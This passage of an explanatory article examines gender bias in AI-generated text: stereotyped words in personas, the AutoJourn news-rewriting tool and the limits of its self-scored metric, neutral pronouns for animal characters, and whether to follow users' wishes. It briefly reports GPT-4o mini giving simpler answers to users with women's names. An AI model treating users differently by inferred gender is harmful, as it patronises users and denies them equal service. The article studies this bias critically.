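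Words more common for women included "empathy", "yoga", "advocate" and "inspire", while those more common for men included "sports" and "basketball". Mickel and colleagues argue that even praise can do harm, because stories about inspiring women credit individual effort and distract from the barriers women face. That is debatable for any one biography, and a word such as "awards" is not insulting in itself. The stronger evidence of stereotyping is that many of the differences recur across occupations unrelated to yoga or sport.

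Improving characters' traits can also reduce the share of women. A developer who wanted less passive heroes could train a model to write more characters with stereotypically male traits. If the characters' gender were left unspecified, the results from Masoudian and colleagues suggest that the model might write more boys.

### Checking and rewriting the text

A publisher can run a model's output through software that looks for bias and rewrites the text, instead of changing the model. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) presents a demonstration of this for news. The user picks a Reddit discussion, and GPT-4o lists opinions for and against, merges them into a summary and writes an article with a headline.

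A separate model, trained on news sentences labelled for bias, then gives each sentence in the article a probability of being biased. Another model labels the kind of bias, such as political or racial. When the user clicks a button, a rewriting model generates a neutral version of each flagged sentence. If that version isn't neutral enough, a GPT model rewrites the sentence instead. The user can accept the replacement.

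The main measure was the relative fall in the detector's probability:

bias reduction = (probability before − probability after) ÷ probability before

A sentence that goes from 0.80 to 0.07, for example, is reduced by 91%. The two rewriting models alone achieved reductions of 82% and 85%, and adding the GPT model to the better one raised this to about 92%. The rewritten sentences stayed very close in wording to the neutral reference sentences.

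These scores show that the rewrites passed AutoJourn's own detector. Ghosh and colleagues don't report whether people found the new sentences less biased. The same detector probably also triggers the GPT model, and if so, the 92% is partly a result of the method's design. In a sample report, the software changed "contentious dynamics" to "dynamics" and "a careful blend of diplomacy" to "a blend of diplomacy". It also put "US-China" in lower case in the second of these sentences.

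Ghosh and colleagues report no test on gender, and the tool might not do well on one. In the invented headline "Mother of three charms rival into shipping deal", the detector might flag "charms", but it could miss "mother of three", which is a plain statement of fact, and AutoJourn has no headline about a man in the same position to compare it with.

Ghosh and colleagues strongly caution against using the system for high-stakes editorial work without human oversight. The advice is sensible for factual errors, but nobody seems to have tested whether editors catch gender stereotypes in AI-written headlines. Like the software, an editor who approves one headline at a time has difficulty seeing a pattern across many.

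People seem to agree more about specific qualities of a text than about whether it is biased, so a newsroom might get better results by asking its editors "Would we mention his children?" than by telling them to remove bias. It could also count how often its last few hundred AI-written headlines mention family for women and for men.

### Neutral wording, balance and the user's wishes

The easiest goal to reach is neutral wording, since a model that never writes "he" or "she" can't assign the wrong gender. *Neutrality Bites* argues that in fiction this can make matters worse, because models don't avoid gender consistently. They call some talking animals "it" and nearly all the others "he", so "she" hardly ever appears.

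The models wrote fewer female and male animals than human writers did, and the gap was much larger for female animals, which fits this argument. It isn't proof, because people and models differ in many other ways, and nobody has compared a model with and without training to be neutral.

The researchers welcome wider use of neutral language and want more characters who are neither male nor female. But they object that an animal called "it" doesn't represent such characters either, and the models almost never used "they" for a single animal.

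Neutral wording suits headlines better than long stories. "Hale buys rival shipping line" is a good headline whatever Hale's gender, and a rule against mentioning gender unless it matters to the news would have stopped BART from inventing a "first female executive". In a long story, repeating "the bear" becomes awkward. Readers may also assume a gender themselves, and The Pudding's survey suggests they would assume "he" more often than "she".

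*Neutrality Bites* proposes that developers look for post-training methods that spread roles and possibilities more evenly across characters. Measures of success should count neutral characters without treating neutrality as the ideal. This would let a model write a definite "she" or "he" in each story and still be fair over a hundred stories.

Spreading gender evenly also has problems. Someone has to choose the right proportions, and an even split between women and men can still leave out everyone else. In Mickel and colleagues' study, no persona from GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.1 was nonbinary. An even split also doesn't prevent stereotyped descriptions, such as a doctor who is written as gentle because she is a woman. A model could instead write the character and plot first and assign the gender at random afterwards, though nobody seems to have tested this. That should weaken the link between gender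 and temperament, but it would sometimes produce historically implausible characters, such as a female medieval pope.

The case for following the user's wishes is that the story is for them. A parent who asks for a princess because their daughter loves princesses should get one, and it would be rude to supply an engineer instead. Users may also welcome some gender-based differences they didn't ask for, such as a main character of their own gender.

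A user's name or the word "daughter" doesn't show what the user wants. In a random sample of chats, GPT-4o mini used slightly more layman-friendly language when the user had a woman's name and more technical terms when the user had a man's name. The messages were identical, so the women hadn't asked for simpler answers. With bedtime stories, the parent who types the request isn't the child who hears the story, and may never notice that someone else's son got a story with a rocket in it.

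It seems reasonable to follow the user's stated wishes and aim for balance in whatever they leave open. That doesn't settle what to do when the user asks for a stereotype, such as a story that teaches a girl to be ladylike. A chatbot could write the story as asked and let the heroine solve the problem herself, though some parents would object to that too.
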